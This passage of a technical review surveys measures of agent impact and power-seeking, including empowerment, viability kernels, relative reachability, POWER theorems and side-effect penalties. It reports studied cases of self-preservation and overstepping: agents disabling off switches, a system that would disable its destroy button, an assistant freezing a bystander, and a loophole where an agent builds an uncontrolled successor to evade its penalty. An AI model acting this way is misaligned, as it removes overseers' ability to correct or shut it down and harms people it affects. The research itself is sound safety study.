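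Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a review also titled *Empowerment*, show that if every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. One step from H can lead to four states, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. One step from A can lead to A or H, which gives 1 bit, and one step from D gives 0 bits. With two steps, A also gives 2 bits, so whether moving to A looks like a loss depends on the horizon.

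Salge and colleagues also describe an agent in a maze that can move in four directions or wait. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, but even without walls the agent can end on at most 61 different squares, so its empowerment is at most about 5.9 bits.

Empowerment also requires that the agent's actions affect which state it reaches. If every action in some state leads to A or B with equal probability, the agent may end up in either, but its empowerment is zero.

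Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is too sensitive to how a designer encodes the actions. The objection applies to step size, because an agent can reach fewer places in n steps if its designer splits each move into two half-moves. Duplicate actions don't cause this problem. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an example with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks among them uniformly, the outcome reveals less than a tenth of a bit about which action it took. But empowerment is calculated with the probabilities that maximise this information. Here the one different action gets half of the probability, and the result is the full 1 bit.

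Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment depends on how many outcomes are available, not which ones. If an agent destroys a dish of sushi and puts a vase in its place, its empowerment could stay the same. Relative reachability would register the loss of every state that included the sushi.

A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to reach any of their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and a robot assistant that controls what the person's actions affect. In one setting, the person can flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals, but can't make progress on any goal. Empowerment, calculated over the whole sequence of states, is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits, because the person has eight choices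 at each of three steps. In the other setting, the switches do nothing and the person can reach any of the four goals, but empowerment is only log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first setting.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this with Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure. For each goal g in a chosen family, C(g) is the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it. The person's power is log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where an exponent ζ above 1 gives extra weight to reliable success. The setting that lets the person attain all four goals scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the useless switches score minus infinity.

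The paper's simulations, which had no useless switches, ranked states in 1,000 random environments by empowerment and by a score that rises with the goal-based measure. The average rank correlation was only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Someone still has to choose the family of goals for the goal-based measure, as with the reward functions for attainable utility.

### The viability kernel

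Reachability and empowerment are matters of degree, whereas a state is either inside the viability kernel or outside it. The kernel is the largest set of states within given limits that a system can stay in forever by following a suitable policy. *Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1989) describes such kernels as "largest closed controlled invariant subsets".

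*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) finds the kernel by starting with the set of all states that aren't failures and removing any state from which every action leads outside the set. Removing one state may leave others with no action that stays in the set, so the procedure repeats until there are no more states to remove.

If D is off limits in the graph, the kernel is H, A and B. Suppose the graph also has a corridor, C, that the agent can enter from H. The agent can't stop there, and the only exit leads to D. C is acceptable in itself, but the first round of trimming removes it. An agent that only checks whether its next state is D could walk into C and then have no acceptable move left. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the same point about controllers in general, that obeying a limit one step at a time isn't enough because a controller that hasn't failed yet may already be unable to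 avoid failure.

In the fishery with growth rate r = 0.2, if boats must land at least 0.04K tonnes every year, or 4% of a full stock, the kernel contains every stock above about 0.28K. A stock of 0.2K is outside it, even though the boats could keep landing 0.04K for about eleven years before the fish ran out. If the minimum were 0.06K, which is more than the stock can grow in a year, the kernel would be empty. *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* notes in its definition that the kernel may be empty.

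A system outside the kernel will break its limits under any available control. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies this to a lake beside farmland. From some states, even the strictest control leads either to excess nutrients in the lake or to farming that can't sustain itself. The remaining options are to relax the limits, allow stronger controls or change how the system works.

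Exact kernels are hard to compute, but *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) shows how to approximate them from inside and outside. Any set of acceptable states that the system can stay inside is part of the kernel, so relying on such a set is safe but may exclude other good states. Checking only a fixed number of steps ahead can include states outside the kernel. In the fishery, for example, a stock of 0.2K would pass a ten-year check.

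The viability kernel doesn't rank the states inside it, so a state with one safe path left counts the same as a state with a hundred. It also doesn't depend on any goal. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) pairs it with the capture basin, which contains the states from which a system can reach a given target.

### What counts as one state

Relative reachability depends on how a designer divides the world into states. Suppose A is a room, and a more detailed map divides it into 100 floor tiles. There are now 103 states, and without discounting, moving to D scores 102/103, or about 0.99, instead of 0.75. If the map instead divides D into 100 tiles that the agent can walk between, moving to D loses only H, A and B and scores 3/103, or about 0.03, even though the agent still cannot leave D.

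Random reward functions don't solve this problem. Turner and colleagues drew random rewards between 0 and 1 across the states. If each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw, the reward for a single state averages 0.5, but the highest reward among 100 tiles averages 0.99. For about 97% of such goals, the best state is in the room with 100 tiles, only because the map shows that room in more detail.

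Empowerment has the same weakness, though its definition at least makes the choice explicit. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right only if the sensor registers the hands as well as the page. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the sensor as a matrix that selects which parts of the state count. A sensor that registered only the agent's room would not detect the tiles.

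Dividing a room into tiles does not change the viability kernel. Whoever set the limits has already decided which differences matter, so each tile in an acceptable room is as acceptable as the room was.

Naiff and Goel (2023) conclude in *Low-impact agency* that a measure of impact has to specify what people care about. They repeat an argument against relying on a natural level of description, such as the positions of large objects. An AI's actions might nudge the Earth slightly, and over a billion years this could shift the orbits of the planets. Killing every human would displace far less mass, so it would count as trivial by comparison under such a measure.

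### Weights and samples

Even if people agree on a list of states, relative reachability gives each state the same weight, 1/|S|. Krakovna and colleagues suggest unequal weights, which an agent could learn from human feedback. For example, if D has a weight of 0.7 and the other three states have 0.1 each, then without discounting, moving to D scores 0.3 instead of 0.75.

The drawback is that people have to judge which futures matter, and a general measure was meant to spare them that judgement. Weights also reflect only what people know at the time, and before the search in Jalisco they did not know about the wild corn.

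Computing the measure exactly is also difficult, because it requires R for every pair of states. A hundred vases, each intact or broken, have about 10³⁰ possible states. Krakovna and colleagues call exact relative reachability intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of squares, and suggest using a set of representative states instead. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that empowerment takes a notoriously large amount of computation and that researchers often have to approximate it.

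Attainable utility is easier to compute because an agent needs to learn only one value function for each goal. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, five random reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour, such as not pushing a crate into a corner. They take this as evidence that the values of different goals are correlated, so that protecting a few goals protects many others. This is plausible in a small grid, where getting a crate stuck rules out a large share of all states and so affects almost any random goal. A narrower loss could easily go undetected. If an action harms only one goal in a hundred, there is about a 95% chance that none of five random goals will be affected.

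In a large world an agent also rarely returns to exactly the same state. If it moves a chair and puts it back a millimetre out of place, it hasn't reached the original state. Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent gets credit of e^(−δ) at each step, where δ is the distance between its current state and the target, so a near miss earns almost full credit. But someone has to define that distance, including how far a mended vase is from an intact one. The variant also leaves the tile problem unsolved, since the average still includes every tile.

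### Reachable in principle and in practice

R(x; y) measures reachability under the best possible policy, which real agents might never find. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. If some policy can mend a vase with certainty, breaking the vase counts as fully reversible under undiscounted reachability, however unlikely the repair is in practice.

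Discounting helps if the repair is slow. At γᵣ = 0.9, a state 50 steps away has a reachability of only about 0.005. But Krakovna and colleagues note that R accounts only for time, so a state one step away scores 0.9 even if that step is ruinously expensive.

Rahaman and colleagues record an agent acting at random, instead of following the best policy, and fit a function h to the recordings so that h rises as much as possible over time. States with more broken vases tend to come later and so have a higher h. The increase in h between two states indicates how unlikely random behaviour is to undo the change. These increases add up, so breaking a hundred vases scores about a hundred times as much as breaking one, whereas relative reachability levels off.

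This approach also has drawbacks. A random agent explores little of a complex world and almost never carries out a skilled repair, so h can rise sharply for damage that a competent agent could undo. Two states can also have the same h when neither can be reached from the other, which makes a change between them look possible and reversible.

Estimating R from experience can also make losses look too large. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues first treated all states as unreachable from one another and updated R only when the agent made a new transition. An agent that had moved from H to A but had never tried going back would count the move as a loss.

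## Whether far-sighted agents keep options open, and whose options

A reachable set describes what an agent could still do, but not whether the agent has any reason to keep that set large. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, actions that leave more options open are optimal for most reward functions. But these theorems are about the agent's own options, and keeping those open may reduce other people's options.

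### POWER

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

The reward function R gives each state a reward. V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent could collect from s under R, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

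Suppose the graph has a hub H, side states A and B and a dead end D, and each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent at D collects the same reward forever, which averages 0.5. An agent at H can go to whichever of the four states has the highest reward and stay there, and the highest of four draws averages 0.8. Neither average depends on γ. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ for rewards in this range. At γ = 0.99, moving from H to A therefore lowers POWER by at most 0.01, while moving from H to D lowers it by 0.3.

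These values depend on the chosen reward functions. If D is the only state that ever has a reward, it has as much POWER as H.

### Left or right

In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent starts at a junction with three exits and can't come back. The left exit leads to two states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 or alternate between the two, but can't stay in L2. The right exit leads to R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The third exit leads to a terminal state, which represents shutdown.

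With uniform random rewards, the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, and R1 has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. L1 has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. This is less than 2/3 because an agent that prefers L2 can only be in L2 every other step.

Suppose a reward function makes left better than right. If each left-hand state swaps rewards with its counterpart on the right, the agent can earn on the right everything it could previously earn on the left, so right becomes better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, but not every reward function that favours right has a partner that favours left. For example, if L2 and R2 each give a reward of 1 and all other states give 0, right is better both before and after the swap because the agent can stay in R2.

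"Most reward functions" here means that if you take any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, right beats left in at least as many cases as left beats right.

The comparison covers only two actions at a time, so the favoured action can still be wrong for most reward functions. With uniform random rewards and γ close to 1, going right is best for about 47% of reward functions, going left for 29% and shutting down for 24%. Shutdown is best less often when there are more alternatives. If the agent could choose among 99 other states to stay in, shutdown would be best for only 1% of reward functions.

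The agent in these theorems already knows its reward function and has nothing to learn, so the result is different from option value in the economists' sense. The uncertainty is an outside observer's, who doesn't know which state the agent likes best and can only say that it is more likely to be where there are more states.

### Which results hold at every discount factor

| Result | Condition | Proved for |
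|---|---|---|
| States with more options have more POWER | Exact copy | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
| Actions that leave more options are optimal more often | Exact copy | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
| States with more long-run outcomes have more POWER | Copy of the long-run outcomes | γ = 1 and, where the difference is strict, γ close enough to 1 |
| Agents end up more often in larger sets of long-run outcomes, and so tend to avoid shutdown | Copy of the long-run outcomes | γ = 1 |

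"More" means "at least as much" in each case. For the two results that hold at every γ, Turner and colleagues prove a strict advantage only when γ is strictly between 0 and 1. Those results also require the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, including when the agent visits each state, so one extra step of corridor on the right would break the match.

The other two results compare only the states or cycles that an agent can keep visiting forever. They ignore timing because at γ = 1 the agent maximises its average reward per step, so how it reaches those states doesn't matter. Because POWER changes continuously with γ, a strict difference in POWER at γ = 1 persists for values close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave open whether their result about which actions are optimal also extends to these values, so their conclusion about shutdown is proved only for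 agents that don't discount at all.

The action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal for most reward functions. In one example, an action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the alternative is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

### What this implies about myopic agents

An agent at a fork can go left, into a corridor with one room at the end, or right, into a corridor with two rooms. It then picks a room and stays there. If every corridor and room has a uniform random reward, going right is better for 50% of reward functions at γ = 0, 52% at γ = 0.1, 62% at γ = 0.5 and 67% at γ = 0.9. The advantage of the side with more rooms shrinks gradually as the horizon shortens, and at γ = 0 only the corridor rewards matter.

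A fully myopic agent therefore has no reason either to preserve options for later use or to destroy them. It reliably destroys them when the immediate reward comes from the destruction itself, as it does for a fishing fleet. The theorems treat every assignment of rewards to states alike, so they can't show how common such situations are.

A long horizon does not guarantee protection either. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer options. But this is only a tendency across reward functions, and the agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly is an exception.

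### Do the theorems apply to trained systems?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its rewards, because engineers don't choose reward functions at random. His example is a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make a crime much more likely.

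Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements are more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Later work replaces arbitrary goals with goals consistent with an agent's training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar argued formally in 2023 that an agent that learns such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This approach is closer to how developers make real systems, but it still depends on an assumption about which of those goals the agent learns, and Thorstad's objection applies to that assumption too.

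Thorstad also offers some evidence that trained values aren't arbitrary. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One answer from an old model is weak evidence about how a more capable agent would act if it had the means.

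The symmetry conditions are another weakness. Turner and colleagues say the conditions for the every-γ results are hard to satisfy, and that irregular chance events can break even the looser ones. Thorstad shows that a designer could also satisfy the conditions artificially. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of states where the agent only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it and never leaving. Either designers could remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would regard all its states as much the same, so the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will choose. The second possibility seems more realistic, and it is the same difficulty as dividing a room into tiles.

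Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited claim. If one choice lets an agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that another choice allows, and some others, then an agent with randomly generated preferences is more likely to take the first choice than the second. The claim applies to survival if a surviving agent could always produce the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

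However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank all of these choices and predict what such agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option X lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Option Y lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers X, which rules it out, while Y leaves a 1/12 chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers Y, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. The argument for power-seeking is therefore much stronger when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome suits almost any goal.

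The theorems also describe optimal policies, which real systems rarely learn. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy leads a person to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. They also describe an agent choosing between a state with two easily found exits and a state with three. Two of the three exits each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. POWER is higher in the state with three exits, although an agent that learns by trial and error has more usable options in the state with two. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER based on the best policy an agent knows, but their main theorems don't use it. They expect their conclusions to apply to learned policies because training aims to bring policies closer to optimal. *The Veto Variable* notes that Turner has since argued that trained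 policies don't optimise reward, which weakens this inference.

Thorstad's broadest point is that an agent can find something useful without doing whatever it takes to get it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it. The theorems identify an incentive, which an agent's other values may outweigh. They also don't establish that an agent would have to disempower people to keep its own options open. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could reduce the agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

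### Whose options count

Suppose a person and a robot are in a hall with three locked rooms, and the person holds the only keycard. The robot has one chance to take or copy the card, and the person can't take the card back. In the table, the hall counts as a place, and the robot's POWER is calculated from rewards that depend on the robot's location and are drawn uniformly at random.

| Robot's action | Places the person can reach | Places the robot can reach | Robot's POWER afterwards |
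|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the card | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Take the card | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Copy the card | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |

For three quarters of these reward functions, the place with the highest reward is one of the rooms, so the robot earns more by taking the card than by leaving it. Copying the card earns the robot just as much, and the person loses nothing. But if copying takes one step longer, a robot that discounts the future and gets the most reward in a room will take the card instead, because its reward doesn't account for the person's loss.

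The robot might then offer to open doors on request. Every arrangement of people and rooms would still be possible, so a measure based only on whether some policy could reach a state might show no loss. But the person would depend on the robot to go anywhere.

Turner and colleagues say it isn't yet formally understood when POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others. Tarsney also leaves the question open, and gives an example where power isn't scarce. If everyone in a group ordering pizza would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each person has complete control over the toppings. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't defer to each other.

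An assistant can cause the same problem on someone else's behalf. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in small simulated grids where a bystander was also trying to reach goals. Some assistants maximised a version of the user's empowerment, meaning how strongly the user's actions affected later states. Others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. Neither objective included the bystander. The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if their empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

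The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its objective and abilities. Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, so more capable assistants weren't always more harmful. The assistant that inferred goals had the 96% rate, often because it froze the bystander when they moved near the user. The one that maximised empowerment had the 27% rate. Yang and colleagues suggest that its forecasts already assumed a bystander who moved at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

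The comparison with a random assistant affects these figures. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it, so the measure counts a failure to help as disempowerment. Unlike people, the simulated bystanders also never adapted to what the assistant did.

Yang and colleagues then tried adding the user's and bystander's empowerment with equal weights. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user collected less reward, and the researchers found no obvious way to decide how much weight each person should get.

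### An objective based on human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that covers everyone the AI system affects. For each person, the system considers many goals they might have, without trying to learn what they actually want, and calculates I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, the goal-based measure of power that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared with empowerment. C(g) is the person's chance of attaining goal g, discounted for delay and estimated with a model of human behaviour that allows for mistakes. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. In the keycard example, if each place is a possible goal and delay is ignored, the person has 2 bits of power with the card and 0 without it. The robot's own options don't count, so it gains nothing by taking the card for itself.

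The power of everyone at one moment is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ, which must be positive, sets how strongly the formula protects those with least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 0 bits and the other has 4, P is about −0.09, and it stays below 0 however much power the second person gains. With ξ = 3, taking one person's last bit can't be offset by any gain to seven others who start with 1 bit each.

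To extend this over time, Heitzig and Potham convert P at each future step into a measure of disempowerment, discount it, add up the steps and average over chance events. A lower total gives a higher long-term score, so a period of very low power reduces the score a lot. The system favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, because the measure may be wrong. A small discount factor would make the system neglect people's future power.

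Heitzig and Potham derive several behaviours in simple models:

- **Limited menus.** A person who sometimes chooses badly is worse off with too many options. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19.
- **Confirmation.** If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and discounts by 0.99 per step, asking once for confirmation raises C(g) from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly because of the delay and further mistakes.
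- **Commitments.** A system that can bind itself to a policy does at least as well by doing so, because a rational person can then plan around it.
- **Pause and destroy buttons.** The system usually lets a person pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently remove its help.

The last result means that concern for human power doesn't remove the system's incentive to avoid shutdown. The system may disable its pause button if people rely heavily on its help or would press the button often. In one calculation, where a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it, the system keeps the button available only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11.

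Heitzig and Potham also expect such a system to follow social norms and usually share resources equally, but they don't analyse these behaviours formally. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a forerunner of the proposal, lists avoiding irreversible changes among the expected incentives. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge possible undesirable outcomes, such as the system gaining more power than the people it helps or giving them false beliefs about one another.

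Each of the four derivations involves only one person, so none tests how the formula shares power between people. Heitzig and Potham present no experiments with people or with large AI systems, and they call for independent attempts to find failures. The calculations also assume an accurate model of the world and of human behaviour. They have the tile problem too, because they can count a goal many times if it appears in many slightly different versions.

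## Penalties and constraints on actions that cannot be undone

A designer can discourage an agent from closing off future states even if the agent's horizon stays the same. The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward when an action makes other states harder to reach, forbid such actions, or have the agent ask a person about them.

### How a penalty changes the choice

Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

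r − β·d

Here r is the reward for the task, d is the deviation of the agent's new state from a baseline state, and β sets how heavily the deviation counts. The deviation can be unreachability, relative reachability or the change in attainable utility.

In take-or-keep, if Open is the baseline and there is no discounting, moving to Closed has a relative reachability, d, of 0.5, because one of the two states is lost. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares 10 − 0.5β for taking with 2 for keeping, so it keeps if β is above 16. It still looks only one step ahead, but d adds information about later states to the immediate reward.

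However, d does not account for the value of the lost states. If Closed gave 3 per step, taking would be better, but the same penalty would still stop the myopic agent from taking.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible actions. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette, however much someone wanted one. A penalty lets a large enough reward outweigh the loss. Suppose breaking a vase or breaking the eggs incurs a penalty of 0.5β, a shortcut through the vase saves 1 point, and the omelette is worth 50. Any β between 2 and 100 then protects the vase and allows the omelette. But if the shortcut saved 60 points, no value of β would protect the vase and still allow the omelette.

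### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if only the agent changes the world, but otherwise it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that have other causes. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and they test for it in a gridworld with a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt, because many states would have become unreachable once the person ate it.

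The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Under this baseline, the agent has no reason to save the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But the baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their second gridworld, the agent gets 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, and with discounting, states with a broken vase are slightly further away when the vase is intact than when it is already broken. The agent therefore receives a small penalty at every step for having saved the vase. Several agents collected the 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt.

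The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the agent receives the penalty for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by breaking the vase later.

The third gridworld tests whether the measure distinguishes large losses from small ones. A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it is stuck forever, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Neither push lets the agent get back to exactly the same state, because even if the agent returns the box, the agent ends up on the other side of it. Unreachability therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter path. Relative reachability and attainable utility give the corner push a larger penalty because it rules out more options.

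The table shows which combinations failed in these three tests.

| Baseline | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Failed box | Failed sushi | Failed sushi |
| Inaction | Failed box, and vase if discounted | Failed vase, except when undiscounted and counting only losses | Failed vase in most runs |
| Stepwise inaction | Failed box | Passed all three | Passed all three |

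For these results, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored highest on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer who had that measure could use it as the reward. The experiments therefore show that some baselines fail even with a well-chosen β, but they don't show that a designer would find a good β in practice.

The stepwise baseline has weaknesses too, such as missing delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline, so the agent is not penalised. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, with and without its latest action, and compare the two futures. This requires a model of the environment, and their experiments used a perfect one.

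Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for comparison. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent is then not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to define a suitable baseline for each task.

Rahaman and colleagues do not need to simulate inaction. At each step, they reduce the agent's reward by β times any increase in h, their learned score for how late a state tends to occur. But because this compares the new state with the previous one, the agent is also penalised when somebody else causes an irreversible change. In the sushi restaurant, this could again give the agent a reason to interfere.

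### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues turned attainable utility into a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The penalty is the total change in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. Scale is how well it could pursue all of them if it did nothing, and λ plays the same role as β. Dividing the penalty by Scale means that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten makes no difference.

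It also sets a limit on λ. In the gridworlds where the agent gets 1 point for reaching a goal square, getting there ends the episode, so the agent can collect nothing more for any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains so that the penalty discourages an agent from preventing its own shutdown. If someone is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch counts as a gain, which a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage. Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem in their own test. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the off switch if relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, and left it alone if the measure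 counted every change. But they note that penalising gains can also hinder improvements that people want.

Comparing outcomes after a single step misses most of this effect. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, the discount factor is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it on the first step instead of doing nothing changes the attainable total by 1, because the agent could still disable it on the second. Compared with actual shutdown, the difference is 250. The full method therefore simulates several steps of inaction before comparing.

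Turner and colleagues tested it in five gridworlds, with planning agents that had a perfect model and looked nine steps ahead. The full method got the best outcome in all five. An agent with no penalty managed two, and relative reachability with its original inaction baseline managed three. Each design choice mattered somewhere:

| Version | Worlds passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5 | Nothing |
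| Starting-state baseline | 3 | Disabled the off switch, stopped a moving pallet |
| Inaction baseline | 4 | Rescued a vase and then put it back |
| Counting only losses | 4 | Disabled the off switch |
| Learning without a model | 4 | Disabled the off switch |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. Their results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for attainable utility itself.

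Naiff and Goel describe a loophole in measures of this kind, which track only the agent's own abilities. The agent could build a second agent that it doesn't control, and any abilities the second agent gained wouldn't count towards the first agent's penalty. This gets around a limit on gaining power but not a limit on losing it, so the part of the penalty that guards against resisting shutdown is more vulnerable.

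### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in that vase tomorrow.

"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" (Krakovna et al., 2020) treats every state as the possible goal of a future task and gives the agent a bonus for being able to reach it. A goal N steps away contributes γᴺ to the bonus, where γ is the discount factor. On its own, this bonus gives the agent an incentive to interfere with other people. For example, a person who eats some food rules out any future task involving that food, so the agent has a reason to take the food away.

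To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent. It starts from the state that a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, would have produced by now. The real agent gets credit for a goal only once both agents have reached it, so with N′ as the reference agent's distance, the contribution becomes

γ^max(N, N′)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a goal is one step from the agent but three from the reference agent. The goal adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the bonus, and the agent gains nothing from being closer. If the person would have eaten the food by default, the reference agent can never reach a goal that needs it, so the agent earns no bonus for saving the food. Krakovna and colleagues prove that when the outcome of every action is certain, no policy earns a higher bonus than the baseline policy. In that case the bonus also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

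The gridworld experiments were consistent with this. The method avoided both side effects and interference when it used the reference agent, but the agent interfered when the method didn't use one. A simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state didn't prevent side effects when the task itself required an irreversible action.

The method runs its baseline from the start of the episode, contrary to the earlier argument for the stepwise version. Krakovna and colleagues defend the change with the example of an agent that has to leave a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the expected breakage as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the default outcome is that the door stays open and the vase breaks, so it has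 no reason to go back. With a baseline from the start of the episode, the default outcome is an intact vase, so the agent closes the door.

Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both forms of offsetting. They differ because only the rescue was the purpose of the task, and neither baseline contains that information. Naiff and Goel suggest allowing offsetting over a short period, so that the agent cleans up after itself, but not over a long one, because people may have made plans that depend on the change.

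The way a task is done can also make later tasks harder without causing anything permanent. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to move a block to a red region, and a white block is in the way. A myopic planner puts the white block in the blue region. The next task requires that space, so the robot has to move the white block again. A planner that estimates the effort of future tasks puts the white block in the white region the first time, which takes slightly more effort. This requires knowing which tasks are likely, whereas the future-tasks bonus treats every state as equally likely to be a goal.

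### From small grids to larger environments

The gridworlds have only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells in the Game of Life live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns but none for leaving the green cells alone, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed those cells.

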